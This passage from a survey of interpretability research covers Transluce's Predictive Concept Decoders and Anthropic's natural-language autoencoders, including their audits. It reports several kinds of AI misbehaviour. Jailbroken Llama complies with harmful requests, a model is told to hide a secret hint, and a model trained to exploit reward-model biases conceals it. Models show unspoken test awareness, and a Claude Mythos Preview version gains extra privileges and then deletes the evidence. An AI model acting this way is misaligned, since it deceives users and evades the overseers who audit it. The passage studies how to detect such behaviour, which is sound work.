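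Potts answers the critics differently, by denying that insights from interpretability have to lead to specialised designs. His example is positional encoding, which gives a transformer each token's position in the text. Researchers studied transformers and what they had learned, and identified the limitations of absolute encodings, which mark each position separately. They then found schemes that helped models handle much longer texts, which more computing power alone would not have achieved.

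This example is about improving language models, while Steinhardt wants to improve the tools for studying them, but it still limits what his appeal to the bitter lesson can prove. Scale helps only if the design can use it, and finding out why a design has stopped improving may take the kind of human analysis that scale was supposed to replace. The bitter lesson is also about performance, and it gives no reason to expect that a larger assistant will be easier to understand, since the language models that researchers struggle to understand are themselves products of scale.

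Potts thinks the most serious objection is a different one, that interpretability hasn't helped with AI safety. In August 2025 he still had no success story to cite. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic, for instance, OpenAI noticed the problem in the model's behaviour and fixed it by changing its later training and system prompt. As far as the public knows, nobody traced the problem to a circuit. The audit of Sonnet 4.5 comes closer to a success, although it relied on simple steering.

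### Sixteen concepts at a time

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, describe the first system built to this plan. (The lead author is not the Huang who tested OpenAI's neuron descriptions in 2023.) It has two parts, an encoder that turns the subject model's activations into a list of concepts and a decoder that uses the list to answer questions. The subject model is Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the encoder reads its activations at layer 15. For token $i$, with activation $a^{(i)}$, the encoder computes

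$$a'^{(i)} = W_{\text{emb}}\,\mathrm{TopK}\big(W_{\text{enc}}\,a^{(i)} + b_{\text{enc}}\big)$$

The matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ has one row for each of 32,768 concepts. Multiplying it by the activation, a list of 4,096 numbers, and adding the constants $b_{\text{enc}}$ gives every concept a strength. TopK keeps the 16 largest strengths and sets the rest to zero. A second matrix, $W_{\text{emb}}$, turns the result back into a list of 4,096 numbers, the form the decoder needs.

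In a small example with five concepts, the encoder can keep only two. If the strengths are 0.3, 4.1, 1.2, 0 and 2.5, it keeps 4.1 and 2.5. The decoder then receives 4.1 times the second concept's vector plus 2.5 times the fifth's, with no information that the third concept was also somewhat active.

As in LatentQA, the decoder is a trained copy of the subject model, but it receives the encoder's list instead of the original activations, so anything it learns about those activations must come from the list. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so it has to produce a list that is useful for many different questions.

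This is meant to make the answers auditable. If the decoder gives a surprising answer, a person can look up which concepts were active and read their descriptions, which come from Transluce's earlier pipeline for describing neurons. The limit of 16 concepts applies to each token, so a 50-token message can produce 800 entries, and an audit may take a lot of reading. The list also doesn't record how concepts relate to each other. If "doctor", "patient" and "diabetic" are all active at one token, a reader can't tell from the list who has diabetes. Huang and colleagues suggest adding such relations in future versions, which would bring in some of the compositionality that Steinhardt found lacking in the pragmatic plan.

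### Learning from web text

Few questions about activations come with known answers, so Huang and colleagues first trained the encoder and decoder together on a task that needs no labels:

1. Take 48 consecutive tokens of web text and divide them into a prefix, a middle and a suffix of 16 tokens each.
2. Run the subject model on the prefix and middle, and pass its activations at the middle tokens through the encoder.
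3. Have the decoder predict the suffix, one token at a time, from the encoded activations and the suffix so far.

If $s^{(t)}$ is the suffix token at position $t$ and $\mathcal{E}(a)$ stands for the encoded activations, training minimises

$$L_{\text{next-token}} = -\sum_{t=1}^{16} \log p\big(s^{(t)} \mid s^{(1)},\dots,s^{(t-1)},\, \mathcal{E}(a)\big)$$

The decoder never receives the prefix or the middle as text. The middle activations also contain information about the prefix, so the encoder does better if it passes on information about the context as well as the current words.

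In pretraining, the decoder learns to predict the text that actually appeared on the web page, which may differ from what the subject model would have predicted. It can therefore learn a good deal about what activations reveal about a text without learning how the subject model will behave. The researchers also tried training the decoder to match the subject model's predictions, which is closer to the aim of explaining that model, but this worked slightly worse, and the interpretability of the concepts seemed to stop improving sooner.

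A technical problem also appeared during long runs. Many concepts "died", meaning that they were never among the 16 strongest for any token. In a run on 72 million tokens, nearly a third did so. The researchers therefore added a second loss to revive them. For each activation $a$, it takes the 500 concepts that come closest to being active out of those that have been inactive for the last million tokens, and moves their directions towards $a$:

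$$L_{\text{aux}} = -\frac{\epsilon}{500} \sum_{i \in I} W_{\text{enc},i} \cdot a$$

Here $I$ is the set of 500 concepts, $W_{\text{enc},i}$ is the direction of concept $i$, and $\epsilon$ is 0.0001. The product $W_{\text{enc},i} \cdot a$ grows as the direction aligns with the activation, so minimising the loss makes the concept more likely to be active in similar contexts. With this addition, more than 90% of the concepts stayed active.

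Two other remedies had failed, one of them borrowed from research on sparse autoencoders. Without the extra loss, doubling the data from 36 to 72 million tokens made the concepts cover fewer of the user attributes the researchers tested. This supports the point of Potts's example, since the additional data helped only after people had diagnosed the problem and designed a fix.

### Learning to answer questions

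For the second stage, Huang and colleagues froze the encoder and trained the decoder on a dataset about what the subject model assumes about its user. In one example, the system message identifies the user as a woman, and the user asks what might help with brain fog. The decoder gets only the concepts from the user's message and has to predict which gender the model is assuming. The dataset includes only conversations in which the model's answers to several questions agree with the assumption, so its labels depend on both the system message and the model's behaviour.

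The researchers trained the decoder on 78 user attributes, such as employment and marital status, and tested it on age and gender. With little pretraining, it did worse than LatentQA, which receives the activations directly. From 36 million pretraining tokens onward, the two were comparable, so the bottleneck did little to reduce performance on this task. Replacing the encoder with a sparse autoencoder gave poor results, evidently because the decoder needs concepts learned together with it.

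Those concepts don't always make sense to a person. In an example where the model assumes the user is male, two of the relevant concepts have descriptions that mention the names "Jeff" and "Luis". A reader who doesn't already know about the model's assumption might miss the connection and conclude that the conversation is about someone called Jeff.

### Jailbreaks, secret hints and injected concepts

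The main tests concern behaviour that the subject model doesn't report accurately. One set uses jailbreaks, prompts that get a model to give help it would normally refuse. Huang and colleagues used three known methods to disguise requests for help with 50 harmful actions. "Dream" puts the request in a story about a student who dreams of a lesson, "Distractors" hides it among harmless writing tasks, and "3 Words" splits it between characters in a word game. They kept only the cases in which Llama complied.

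The decoder received the concepts from the prompt, without Llama's reply, and a question such as "What is the assistant thinking about right now?" An answer counted as aware of the jailbreak only if it named the whole harmful action. For comparison, the researchers put similar questions to LatentQA and to Llama itself, sometimes with Llama's reply included. Because the wording affected the results, they tried three questions and reported the best result for each method and jailbreak.

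The Predictive Concept Decoder did best on average. On Dream, it named the action 50% of the time, while every other method stayed below 30%. On 3 Words, the most complicated disguise, the bottleneck greatly reduced its performance. When the researchers removed the bottleneck at test time and gave the decoder the full activations, its success rate more than tripled, even though it had never trained on such inputs. The activations contained information that was missing from the list of 16 concepts. Removing the bottleneck recovers that information but leaves no list for a person to audit.

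Allowing 32 concepts per token instead of 16 also helped, but 64 sometimes made the results worse because the input differed too much from the decoder's training data. With its bottleneck removed, the decoder did much better than LatentQA, which has the same design and was trained on the same text. Huang and colleagues suggest that training through a bottleneck forced the decoder to use finer detail.

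In the second test, Llama had to name a prime number, such as the 9,973rd, which it couldn't do unaided. The researchers then added the answer to the prompt as a "top-secret shortcut" and told the model to pretend it had worked the number out. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama usually said it had used mathematics. The decoders revealed the hint far more often than Llama did. The version without a bottleneck did best, followed closely by LatentQA, while the 16-concept version performed poorly until it had trained on 72 million tokens.

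In both tests, the decoder could have succeeded by recovering the prompt. Dream and Distractors include the harmful action in plain words, and one of the decoder's answers about the primes repeats the phrase "top-secret shortcut". Li and colleagues raised this objection against earlier decoders. The comparison with Llama's own account also favors the decoder, because the prompt included an order to conceal the hint. A capable language model reading the prompt would have been a more useful baseline. Anyone following Google DeepMind's advice would try that first, and it would probably succeed on the secret hint.

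The third test avoids this problem because the concept doesn't appear in the text that the subject model reads. It follows an experiment by Anthropic's Jack Lindsey, in which Claude Opus 4 detected a concept added to its activations about 20% of the time. For each of 58 concepts, such as "Trumpets" or "Deserts", a language model wrote a short passage hinting at the concept and a similar one about something else. The difference between Llama's activations on the two passages gave a direction, which the researchers added to Llama's activations on the message "Hi." They then asked the decoder whether the assistant was thinking about any specific concepts.

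The Predictive Concept Decoder named the injected concept much more often than either LatentQA or Llama, although it had never trained on altered activations. With enough pretraining, the 16-concept version caught up with the version without a bottleneck. The decoder's answers were not always right, and one answer after the researchers injected "Dog" was about virtual assistants. The experiment is still the best evidence that the system can read something from activations that no reader of the text could know. But the researchers injected the concept themselves and chose its strength, so the experiment doesn't show that the system would find a thought that arose naturally.

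### Why Llama refuses

The concept list matters most when the right answer is unknown. Huang and colleagues gave Llama 50 harmful requests, all of which it refused, usually citing the user's safety. They asked the decoder whether the assistant was more concerned about the user or itself. The decoder mentioned legal liability in about half of its answers.

The researchers then looked at the most active concepts. In 48 of the 50 cases, one of these had a description that mentioned legal or formal contexts and circumstances of responsibility. They regard this as independent support for the decoder's claim, since the descriptions came from a separate process.

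The number is weaker support than it seems. The description begins with "tokens like '.'" and also covers references to future events, so the concept might be active on many prompts that have nothing to do with law. Nearly all of the 50 requests are for help with crimes, and a model could represent their legal side whatever its reason for refusing. A comparison with harmless prompts, and with prompts about crime that Llama answers, would help separate these possibilities. The decoder also works from the list, so its answer is not an independent reading of the activation. Agreement between the two suggests how the decoder arrived at its claim, but doesn't show that the claim is true.

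Suppressing the legal concept would provide stronger evidence. If Llama then refused less often, or gave different reasons, the concept would have some influence on refusals. Google DeepMind also considers a measured change in behaviour better evidence than a feature with a plausible label. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to test directly why a model refused. They also examined Llama's errors in comparing decimals, which an earlier Transluce experiment had corrected by suppressing neurons related to dates.

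### The plateau

The case for this approach depends on it improving with scale, and it did up to a point. Huang and colleagues calculated explanation scores for 400 random concepts and checked whether any single concept could separate users with different attributes, such as married and divorced. Both measures rose with more data, then began to level off between 72 and 144 million tokens, the largest amount they tried. They used the 72-million-token version for the later tests.

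Sparse autoencoders trained on the same text didn't level off in the same way. With fewer than 36 million training tokens, the new encoder's concepts were more interpretable than the autoencoders' features. Beyond that, autoencoders with 50 active features per token overtook it, and in preliminary experiments the encoder didn't benefit from having more active concepts per token. The autoencoder's features also did better in the injected-concept test. For both methods, the 16 entries closest to the injected direction usually included at least one related to the concept, but more of the autoencoder's were directly relevant.

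To find the cause, the researchers built intermediate versions, which were sparse autoencoders trained to preserve Llama's predictions rather than reconstruct its activations. These levelled off too, which suggests that the cause is the training task rather than the decoder. The researchers suspect that the task may be too easy, so that training soon stops pushing the encoder to learn finer concepts, but they haven't tested this.

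This is a difficulty for Steinhardt's argument, because predicting output makes the design "end-to-end" and also seems to cause the plateau. Nanda's team learned little from reconstruction as a measure, but training for it produced the more interpretable dictionary once there was enough data. The decoder also did poorly with an autoencoder's features, and Huang and colleagues describe it as a very rough stand-in for a human reader. If the concepts that suit the decoder best aren't the ones people find easiest to interpret, training against the decoder won't necessarily make the list more readable.

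The plateau also came early. Transluce's later plan for oversight models calls for a trillion tokens of training data, about 14,000 times what the chosen version used. A better training task or a more elaborate encoder might make use of that much data. The researchers suggest a transformer that combines information from several tokens, or an encoder that reads more than one layer. They tested only one subject model, with 8 billion parameters, so the results don't show whether 16 concepts per token would be enough for a much larger model.

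### Transluce's later direction

ICML, a machine-learning conference, lists *Predictive Concept Decoders* among its 2026 papers. Transluce has since put more emphasis on behaviour. Its *Research* page describes oversight models that measure, test and answer questions about how other models behave, but does not mention activations. One of the lab's 2026 reports is titled *Scaling Laws for Finetuning Effect Prediction*. Predicting the effects of fine-tuning suits the first step of Steinhardt's recipe because researchers can check the predictions by fine-tuning the model. But an assistant could learn to make these predictions from examples of training data and the resulting behaviour, without examining the model's internals.

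## Natural-language autoencoders at Anthropic

While Transluce was turning towards behaviour, Anthropic, a company better known for its work on circuits, took up automated description. In May 2026 it published natural-language autoencoders, which describe single activations in ordinary English. Several of the researchers had also worked on attribution graphs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained autoencoders for three Anthropic models, including Claude Opus 4.6, and used the method to audit models before release. Slava Chalnev had independently developed nearly the same design.

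Unlike LatentQA, a natural-language autoencoder needs no questions with known answers, because the test of a description is whether a second model can rebuild the activation from the words alone.

### From activation to text and back

Both halves of the system start as copies of the subject model. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token in a fixed prompt, and writes four or five short passages about it. The reconstructor, which keeps only the subject model's layers up to the one under study, reads that text and outputs a list of numbers. Training brings those numbers closer to the original activation. If $h$ is the activation and $z$ the text, the loss is

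$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{h}\;\mathbb{E}_{z \sim \mathrm{AV}(\cdot \mid h)}\big[\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z)\rVert^2\big]$$

where AV is the verbaliser and AR the reconstructor. The researchers first scale every activation to the same length, so only its direction matters.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, but the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning because words are discrete and can't be adjusted by tiny amounts to see how the error changes. The verbaliser samples descriptions and receives a higher reward for those that lead to a smaller error.

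Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

$$\mathrm{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average activation. If the reconstruction error is 0.15 and always guessing $\bar h$ would give an error of 0.5, the FVE is $1 - 0.15/0.5 = 0.7$.

Neither formula requires the text to be readable, or even related to what the activation represents. An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense when given an activation in place of a token. Some early training runs that started from this point degenerated into garbled text even as the FVE rose.

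The researchers therefore added a "warm start". They gave Claude Opus 4.5 snippets of text and asked what a language model would be "thinking about" when predicting the next words. They then trained the verbaliser to produce Claude's answer from the activation at the end of the snippet, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the answer. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8. A penalty for drifting too far from the warm start's style helped keep the text in English. However, every autoencoder begins by imitating Claude's guesses, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge introduces unknown biases.

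### Rewriting a planned rhyme

To introduce the method, the researchers returned to the couplet about the carrot and the starving rabbit. Attribution graphs had shown Claude 3.5 Haiku planning the rhyme at the line break. The descriptions of Opus 4.6 at the same point repeatedly mentioned a rabbit. They also quoted text that was not in the prompt, including a line about wearing a white jacket.

To find out whether the plan affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese", then had the reconstructor turn the old and new versions into activations. The difference between the two, $\Delta$, gave a direction for steering, which they added at the line break only:

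$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha\,\lVert h\rVert\,\frac{\Delta}{\lVert\Delta\rVert}$$

When the strength $\alpha$ was high enough, the model stopped ending the line with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The steering succeeded only about half the time, and some of the lines were odd, such as one about a mouse "in a house of a cat". Steering with transcoder features had produced the chosen ending in 70% of cases, though on a different model and a larger set of poems.

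Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction, rather than adding a direction to it, had no effect on Opus 4.6. The same replacement consistently made Claude 3.5 Haiku produce "mouse" after the researchers trained an autoencoder at the layer where the earlier circuit study had located the planning. So the description method worked better when circuit research had already identified the relevant layer.

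A direction derived from text full of mice might make a model more likely to write "mouse". A second experiment avoided this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for an odd one. Opus 4.6 nearly always gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions at one token of the prompt and steered the model with the difference. It then gave odd numbers more often than when steered in a random direction.

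This shows that the description captured something that influences the choice of number. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call it the model's belief about its situation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) objects that a representation of the instructions, or a disposition towards a certain output, would respond to the same steering in the same way. The behaviour also changed with the size of the reward, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

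### A description suggests a mechanism and a graph tests it

The two approaches overlap most directly in a case from the audit of Opus 4.6. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool, which the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and did not mention the conflict, which could look like a deliberate attempt to mislead the user about the tool's output.

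The descriptions suggested a simpler explanation, that the model had computed 491 before calling the tool and then used that stored answer. They mentioned deception only at the token where the model gave the answer, so the researchers concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy but had not planned to deceive.

An attribution graph then confirmed the arithmetic part of this account. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was already active on the original problem, so the model had stored its own answer. When the model responded, it attended to both results but more strongly to its own, which explains why it gave that answer instead of the tool's. The graph didn't test the claim about deception, which still rests on the descriptions.

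In another case, the descriptions helped trace a fault to the training data. Early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language of the eventual reply long before the reply began, while mentions of other foreign languages stayed near zero. The researchers suspected that someone had translated the prompts in some training examples into English and left the replies in the original language, and they later found such examples. Nobody had to guess the right question in advance, whereas an auditor with a question-answering decoder would have had to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker.

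### Measuring unspoken evaluation awareness

Safety tests are less informative if a model behaves well only because it recognises them. Models sometimes say they suspect a test, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know how often Opus 4.6 suspects one without saying so. They chose 50 random tokens from the model's replies in each transcript and had another model grade the corresponding descriptions. They counted the model as aware of being tested in a transcript if any description referred to a test or benchmark. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97%.

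Anthropic's announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports that the descriptions indicated the model was aware of being tested in 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive coding, although the model never mentioned it. The figure was 26% for problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and below 1% for ordinary conversations with Claude users.

The comparison with ordinary use is essential because the method flags a transcript if even one of its 50 descriptions mentions a test, which magnifies small errors. If one description in 1,000 wrongly mentioned a test, the method would flag about 5% of transcripts. In a control set of 50 coding sessions, it flagged two (4%), both conversations about designing evaluations. The researchers treated this rate as roughly the noise level. In ten of the 16 evaluations, the method flagged more than 5% of transcripts, and in seven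 of those ten the model's output never expressed any suspicion of being tested.

The researchers could not directly check what the model believed, so they also tested whether the measure responds as it should. Steering the model towards evaluation awareness raised the measure on all six evaluations tested, and steering away lowered it. When Claude rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to sound more like real requests, the measure fell or stayed the same, though several of the differences were within noise.

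Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state differs between tests and real use, but they point out that a state representing how artificial a prompt looks, or its benchmark-like formatting, would pass the same checks. An auditor might not care much about the distinction if either state made the model behave better, but it matters for the claim that the model believed it was being tested.

The measure can also miss awareness that the model states outright. In a simulated blackmail test, Opus 4.6 voiced its suspicions more often than the descriptions mentioned them. One reason is that the measure samples only 50 tokens from a reply thousands of tokens long. But descriptions of tokens right next to the stated suspicion didn't mention it either. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the measure only to compare evaluations, not to estimate how strongly a model suspects a test.

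### An audit for a hidden objective

The hardest test in the paper used a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku that Anthropic had trained to be misaligned. Anthropic first trained the model on invented documents about an Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models, which score a chatbot's replies during training. One supposed bias was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. Anthropic then trained the model to exploit 47 of the biases and to conceal that it was doing so.

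The auditor was an agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6. It could talk to the subject model and, depending on the condition, use a natural-language autoencoder, use a sparse autoencoder or search the training data. To succeed, the auditor had to establish in its report that the model knew its habits were documented reward-model biases, not just that it had those habits.

Auditors who had no access to the training data won 12% to 15% of the time with the natural-language autoencoder and less than 3% of the time without it, even when they had other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the auditor got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, read descriptions from across the reply, and found one that labelled the habit as a known reward-model bias.

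This is a clear advantage over the baselines, but an auditor with the new tool still failed at least 85% of the time. The researchers also extended an earlier study's grading rules so that evidence from the model's internals could count as a win. They considered the old rules unfair to such evidence, which seems reasonable, but the results are not comparable with the earlier study's.

The benefit also depended on the auditor's other tools. The natural-language autoencoder still raised the win rate when the auditor could search all the training data. It gave no benefit when the search covered only the pretraining data, which contained the invented documents. The auditor would search for "reward model" and find the Oxford study almost immediately, so reading descriptions was nearly a distraction. The descriptions mainly helped the auditor connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly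 increase the number of habits it found in any of the conditions.

The choice of layer also mattered. The researchers trained this autoencoder on a layer just before the middle of the network, where earlier circuit research had found a feature for reward-model bias. Descriptions from autoencoders trained on a layer two-thirds of the way through the network, the depth used for the paper's main evaluations, mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Someone auditing an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to pick.

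A later design may reduce this problem. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, trained a verbaliser that reads 28 layers of the open model Qwen3-8B at once. It found secret words that the single-layer version had often missed, and did about as well or better on the other tests. (Mossing works at Anthropic and is also an author of the original paper.)

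The verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so its own weights contained some knowledge of the Oxford study. A reference to the study could have come from the activation or from those weights, an ambiguity Li and colleagues also found in earlier decoders. Either source is useful to an auditor because the knowledge originated in the subject model, but the ambiguity makes the audit's successes weaker evidence that the descriptions report what a particular activation contained.

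### False details

Descriptions often contain false claims about the text the subject model was reading. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, an independent study from the summer 2026 cohort of the MATS research programme, gives Anthropic's figures for Opus 4.6. Claims about the theme of a text were right 64% of the time, claims about named people or things 28%, and claims about specific details 24%. Many of the false claims are close to the truth. For example, for a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser named a real chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

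The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat as Anthropic's training went on. This is awkward for the method, since a false claim should not help reconstruct an activation. When the researchers deleted single claims from descriptions, removing true claims hurt the reconstruction more, on average, than removing false ones. But the effect was too noisy to identify which claims in a particular description were false.

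Repetition is a better guide, because claims that also appear at neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true. The researchers read descriptions for recurring themes and look for independent evidence before trusting a specific claim. They measured these error rates only on claims about the input. Auditors are more interested in claims about the model's intentions, which nobody can check against the text.

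Bazzani and Mossing tried to reduce the errors with an extra reward from a judge, Claude Opus 4.8, which compared each description with the source text. When they used the judge throughout training, the verbaliser learned to write vague descriptions. Using it only for the last 50 training steps substantially improved accuracy, with little added vagueness. But they told the judge not to reward or penalise claims about the model's inner state, so the reward doesn't train the verbaliser to make those claims accurately.

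### Hidden codes, declining prose and cost

Because the verbaliser and reconstructor train together, they could develop a private code in which ordinary-looking wording carries extra information. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested for this by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Each change lowered the FVE only slightly, and the drop did not grow during training. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) also reports that, for one published autoencoder, having an uninvolved model reword the descriptions made little difference.

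Writing quality declined steadily, however, because nothing in the objective rewards good prose. Verbalisers also sometimes copy sentences from the input, which helps the reconstructor without explaining anything. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think that, with enough training, either copying or a private code could replace explanation.

The method also requires a lot of compute. For Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, the reinforcement-learning stage took a day and a half on 16 high-end GPUs. The verbaliser then generates about 500 tokens per activation, so describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take about five million tokens. The researchers consider it impractical to do this for much longer transcripts, so long audits have to rely on selected passages.

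Averaging activations over a stretch of text would reduce the compute needed. In Bazzani and Mossing's tests, averaging helped reveal invented facts, which affected every token in the stretch, but made a secret word harder to find because it showed up mainly at one position.

### Whether a good reconstruction means a good description

Šekrst and Geld's main objection is to the training objective itself. A description can contain enough information to identify an activation, they argue, without correctly explaining what the activation does. The MATS study provides the most striking evidence for this. Its researchers trained autoencoders for the small open model Qwen2.5-7B, and in one run they asked Claude to write false statements for the warm start. They then measured what share of the claims in the descriptions were plausible, meaning true of the text:

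| Warm start | FVE after warm start | Final FVE | Plausible claims after warm start | Plausible claims at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary summaries | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| False statements | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The autoencoder trained on falsehoods reconstructed activations almost as well as the ordinary one, although over 99% of its claims were implausible. Further training also made the ordinary autoencoder less accurate. A low reconstruction error therefore doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate.

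The researchers suggest that a few accurate fragments may provide most of the information the reconstructor uses. Even when told to write only falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last token correctly. An autoencoder whose warm start used only the paragraph about the last token reached an FVE of 0.67. False claims could also carry information if they are false in a consistent way that the reconstructor can learn.

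Two gentler experiments had more encouraging results. When every warm-start summary ended with Cato's demand that Carthage be destroyed, the sentence disappeared within 100 training steps. When Claude instead worked a love of Carthage into the summaries themselves, fewer than 1% of descriptions mentioned the city after 200 steps. Training seems to remove bias that takes up space without helping the reconstruction. These experiments used one small model and a fifth of the usual training documents, and the descriptions from their best autoencoder contained far fewer true claims than those from Anthropic's autoencoder for Opus 4.6.

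Denamganaï tested whether a listener can use a description to rule out a false account. The listener was the reconstructor, which should decode the verbaliser's descriptions better than any person would. It ranked the description of the right activation above descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. But when the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it ranked the original higher only 60.2% of the time. With 35 cases and a standard error of 6.7 points, that result is hard to distinguish from guessing.

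The test treats the verbaliser's own description as true, even though such descriptions contain errors, so some comparisons may have been between two false claims. Still, the result is to be expected, because the loss does not require the verbaliser to exclude alternatives.

### Predicting behaviour, and longer training

An explanation of a model's behaviour should help someone predict how the model would respond to a different prompt. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, tested this on unexpected behaviour in ordinary conversations. In one example, Gemma misstated the range of a function in 26 of 30 replies. When the researchers renamed the function's parameters from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in 1 of 30.

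Claude Opus 4.8 was given a transcript and a proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would change the subject model's behaviour. In some runs it could also consult a natural-language autoencoder, an activation oracle or a sparse autoencoder. None of the three tools improved its predictions over reading the transcript alone, for either of two subject models. The result held with predictors from OpenAI and Google, and after an overnight attempt to optimise how the predictor used the tools. Two of the paper's four authors were lead authors on the original natural-language autoencoder paper, and a third had also worked on it, so hostility to the method is unlikely to explain the result.

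The descriptions usually mentioned both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but they included an explicit statement that one caused the other for only 0.6% of the edits that had an effect. This fits the method's design, since a description of one activation need not include how the model would respond to a different prompt. The result also suggests that success with a deliberately misaligned model may not carry over to behaviour that arises on its own.

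Bazzani and Mossing found a task on which descriptions did help. They had Qwen3-8B guess the historical period of a book, the age of a blogger or the native language of an essay writer. With nearly every wording of the question, it guessed better from descriptions of its own activations than from the text. The activations evidently contained information that the model couldn't report when asked directly. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone, so a more capable model could have replaced the autoencoder here. But an auditor of the most capable models may not have a more capable model to use.

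In the same study, using more computing power for training did not always improve the descriptions. Scores on every evaluation rose greatly in the first 100 training steps. Over the next 400, the autoencoders became better at finding secret words but worse at judging historical period and at describing how the model had solved a maths problem, even though reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that information more useful for reconstruction displaces information useful to an auditor in the text.

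Auditors will often need to examine a fine-tuned copy of a model, and training a new autoencoder for each copy would take a lot of compute. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that, on 12 models fine-tuned to play Taboo, verbalisers trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of positions. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) described the difference between a fine-tuned model's activations and the original's, and recovered the secret word for most of the models they tested.

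Anthropic has continued to use the method in its audits. According to Bazzani and Mossing, the system card (safety report) for Claude Opus 4.8 describes cases in which the model appeared to reason about a grader that neither the prompt nor its reply mentioned. They also cite an early version of Claude Mythos Preview that found a way to gain extra system privileges and then removed the evidence. The natural-language descriptions characterised the clean-up as an attempt to avoid detection. Investigators could confirm from the transcript that the model had removed the evidence, but they would need another method to support the claim about its motive.

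## Coverage, verification and trust in the describer compared across the cases

The table compares the eight cases. Where a case included several systems, it shows one that represents the approach.

| Case | What it explains | Coverage | Main check | Describer model | Work left to people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect-object circuit | How GPT-2 small chooses between two names | 26 of 144 attention heads; 87% of average performance on one task | Patching and knocking out heads | None | Nearly everything |
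| Attribution graphs | How Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches one output | Satisfying insight on about a quarter of prompts tried | Suppressing or strengthening features in the original model | None, except for some draft labels | Labelling and grouping features; designing interventions |
| Contrast-consistent search | Which of two answers a model represents as true (six language models) | One yes-no property | Accuracy on questions with known answers | None | Writing prompts; working out what the direction represents |
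| TextSpan | What attention heads in CLIP's image network respond to | The last four attention layers | Removing heads; measuring CLIP's accuracy | None while it runs, though ChatGPT helped write the phrases | Naming each head's role |
| Transluce's neuron descriptions | What activates each neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | All 458,752 MLP neurons; no attention heads | Predicting activations on new text | Fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, with a Llama simulator | Designing the score; finding its blind spots |
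| Activation Oracles | What chosen activations contain (Qwen3-8B, Claude 3.5 Haiku and others) | Whatever a user selects and asks about | Questions with known answers | A fine-tuned copy of the subject model | Choosing activations; wording questions |
| Predictive Concept Decoders | What Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct represents at layer 15 | 16 concepts per token | Predicting text and user attributes; naming injected concepts | A fine-tuned copy of the subject model, with machine-written concept labels | Asking questions; reading the concept lists |
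| Natural-language autoencoders | Single activations in Claude Opus 4.6 and other models | 60% to 80% of the variance at one layer | Reconstructing the activation; steering with edited text | Two models that start as copies of the subject model | Reading for recurring themes; confirming claims by other means |

### Labelled parts and explained behaviour

The "Coverage" entries use different units, with no known way to convert between them. Transluce's database covers every MLP neuron in Llama, but the share of the model's behaviour that it explains is unknown. The indirect-object circuit includes 18% of GPT-2 small's heads and accounts for most of the model's performance, but only on one narrow task.

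Coverage of components and coverage of behaviour are both easy to inflate. A researcher could reach full component coverage by labelling every neuron "active on some words", or high behaviour coverage by choosing a narrow enough task. Component coverage is therefore informative only alongside the accuracy of the labels. Huang and colleagues found that the descriptions of OpenAI's best-scoring neurons covered only half of the words that activated them, yet all of those neurons would count as explained in a simple tally.

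The coverage of activation decoders and natural-language autoencoders depends on how many descriptions people read. An autoencoder can describe any activation at its layer, but an auditor who reads descriptions for a sample of 50 tokens from a 5,000-token reply has covered 1% of the reply at one layer.

### How much of the processing can go into words

Automated description assumes that words can express what a model is doing. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues (2026) asked the narrower question of how much of a model's internal activity takes a form the model itself could report. They worked mainly with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

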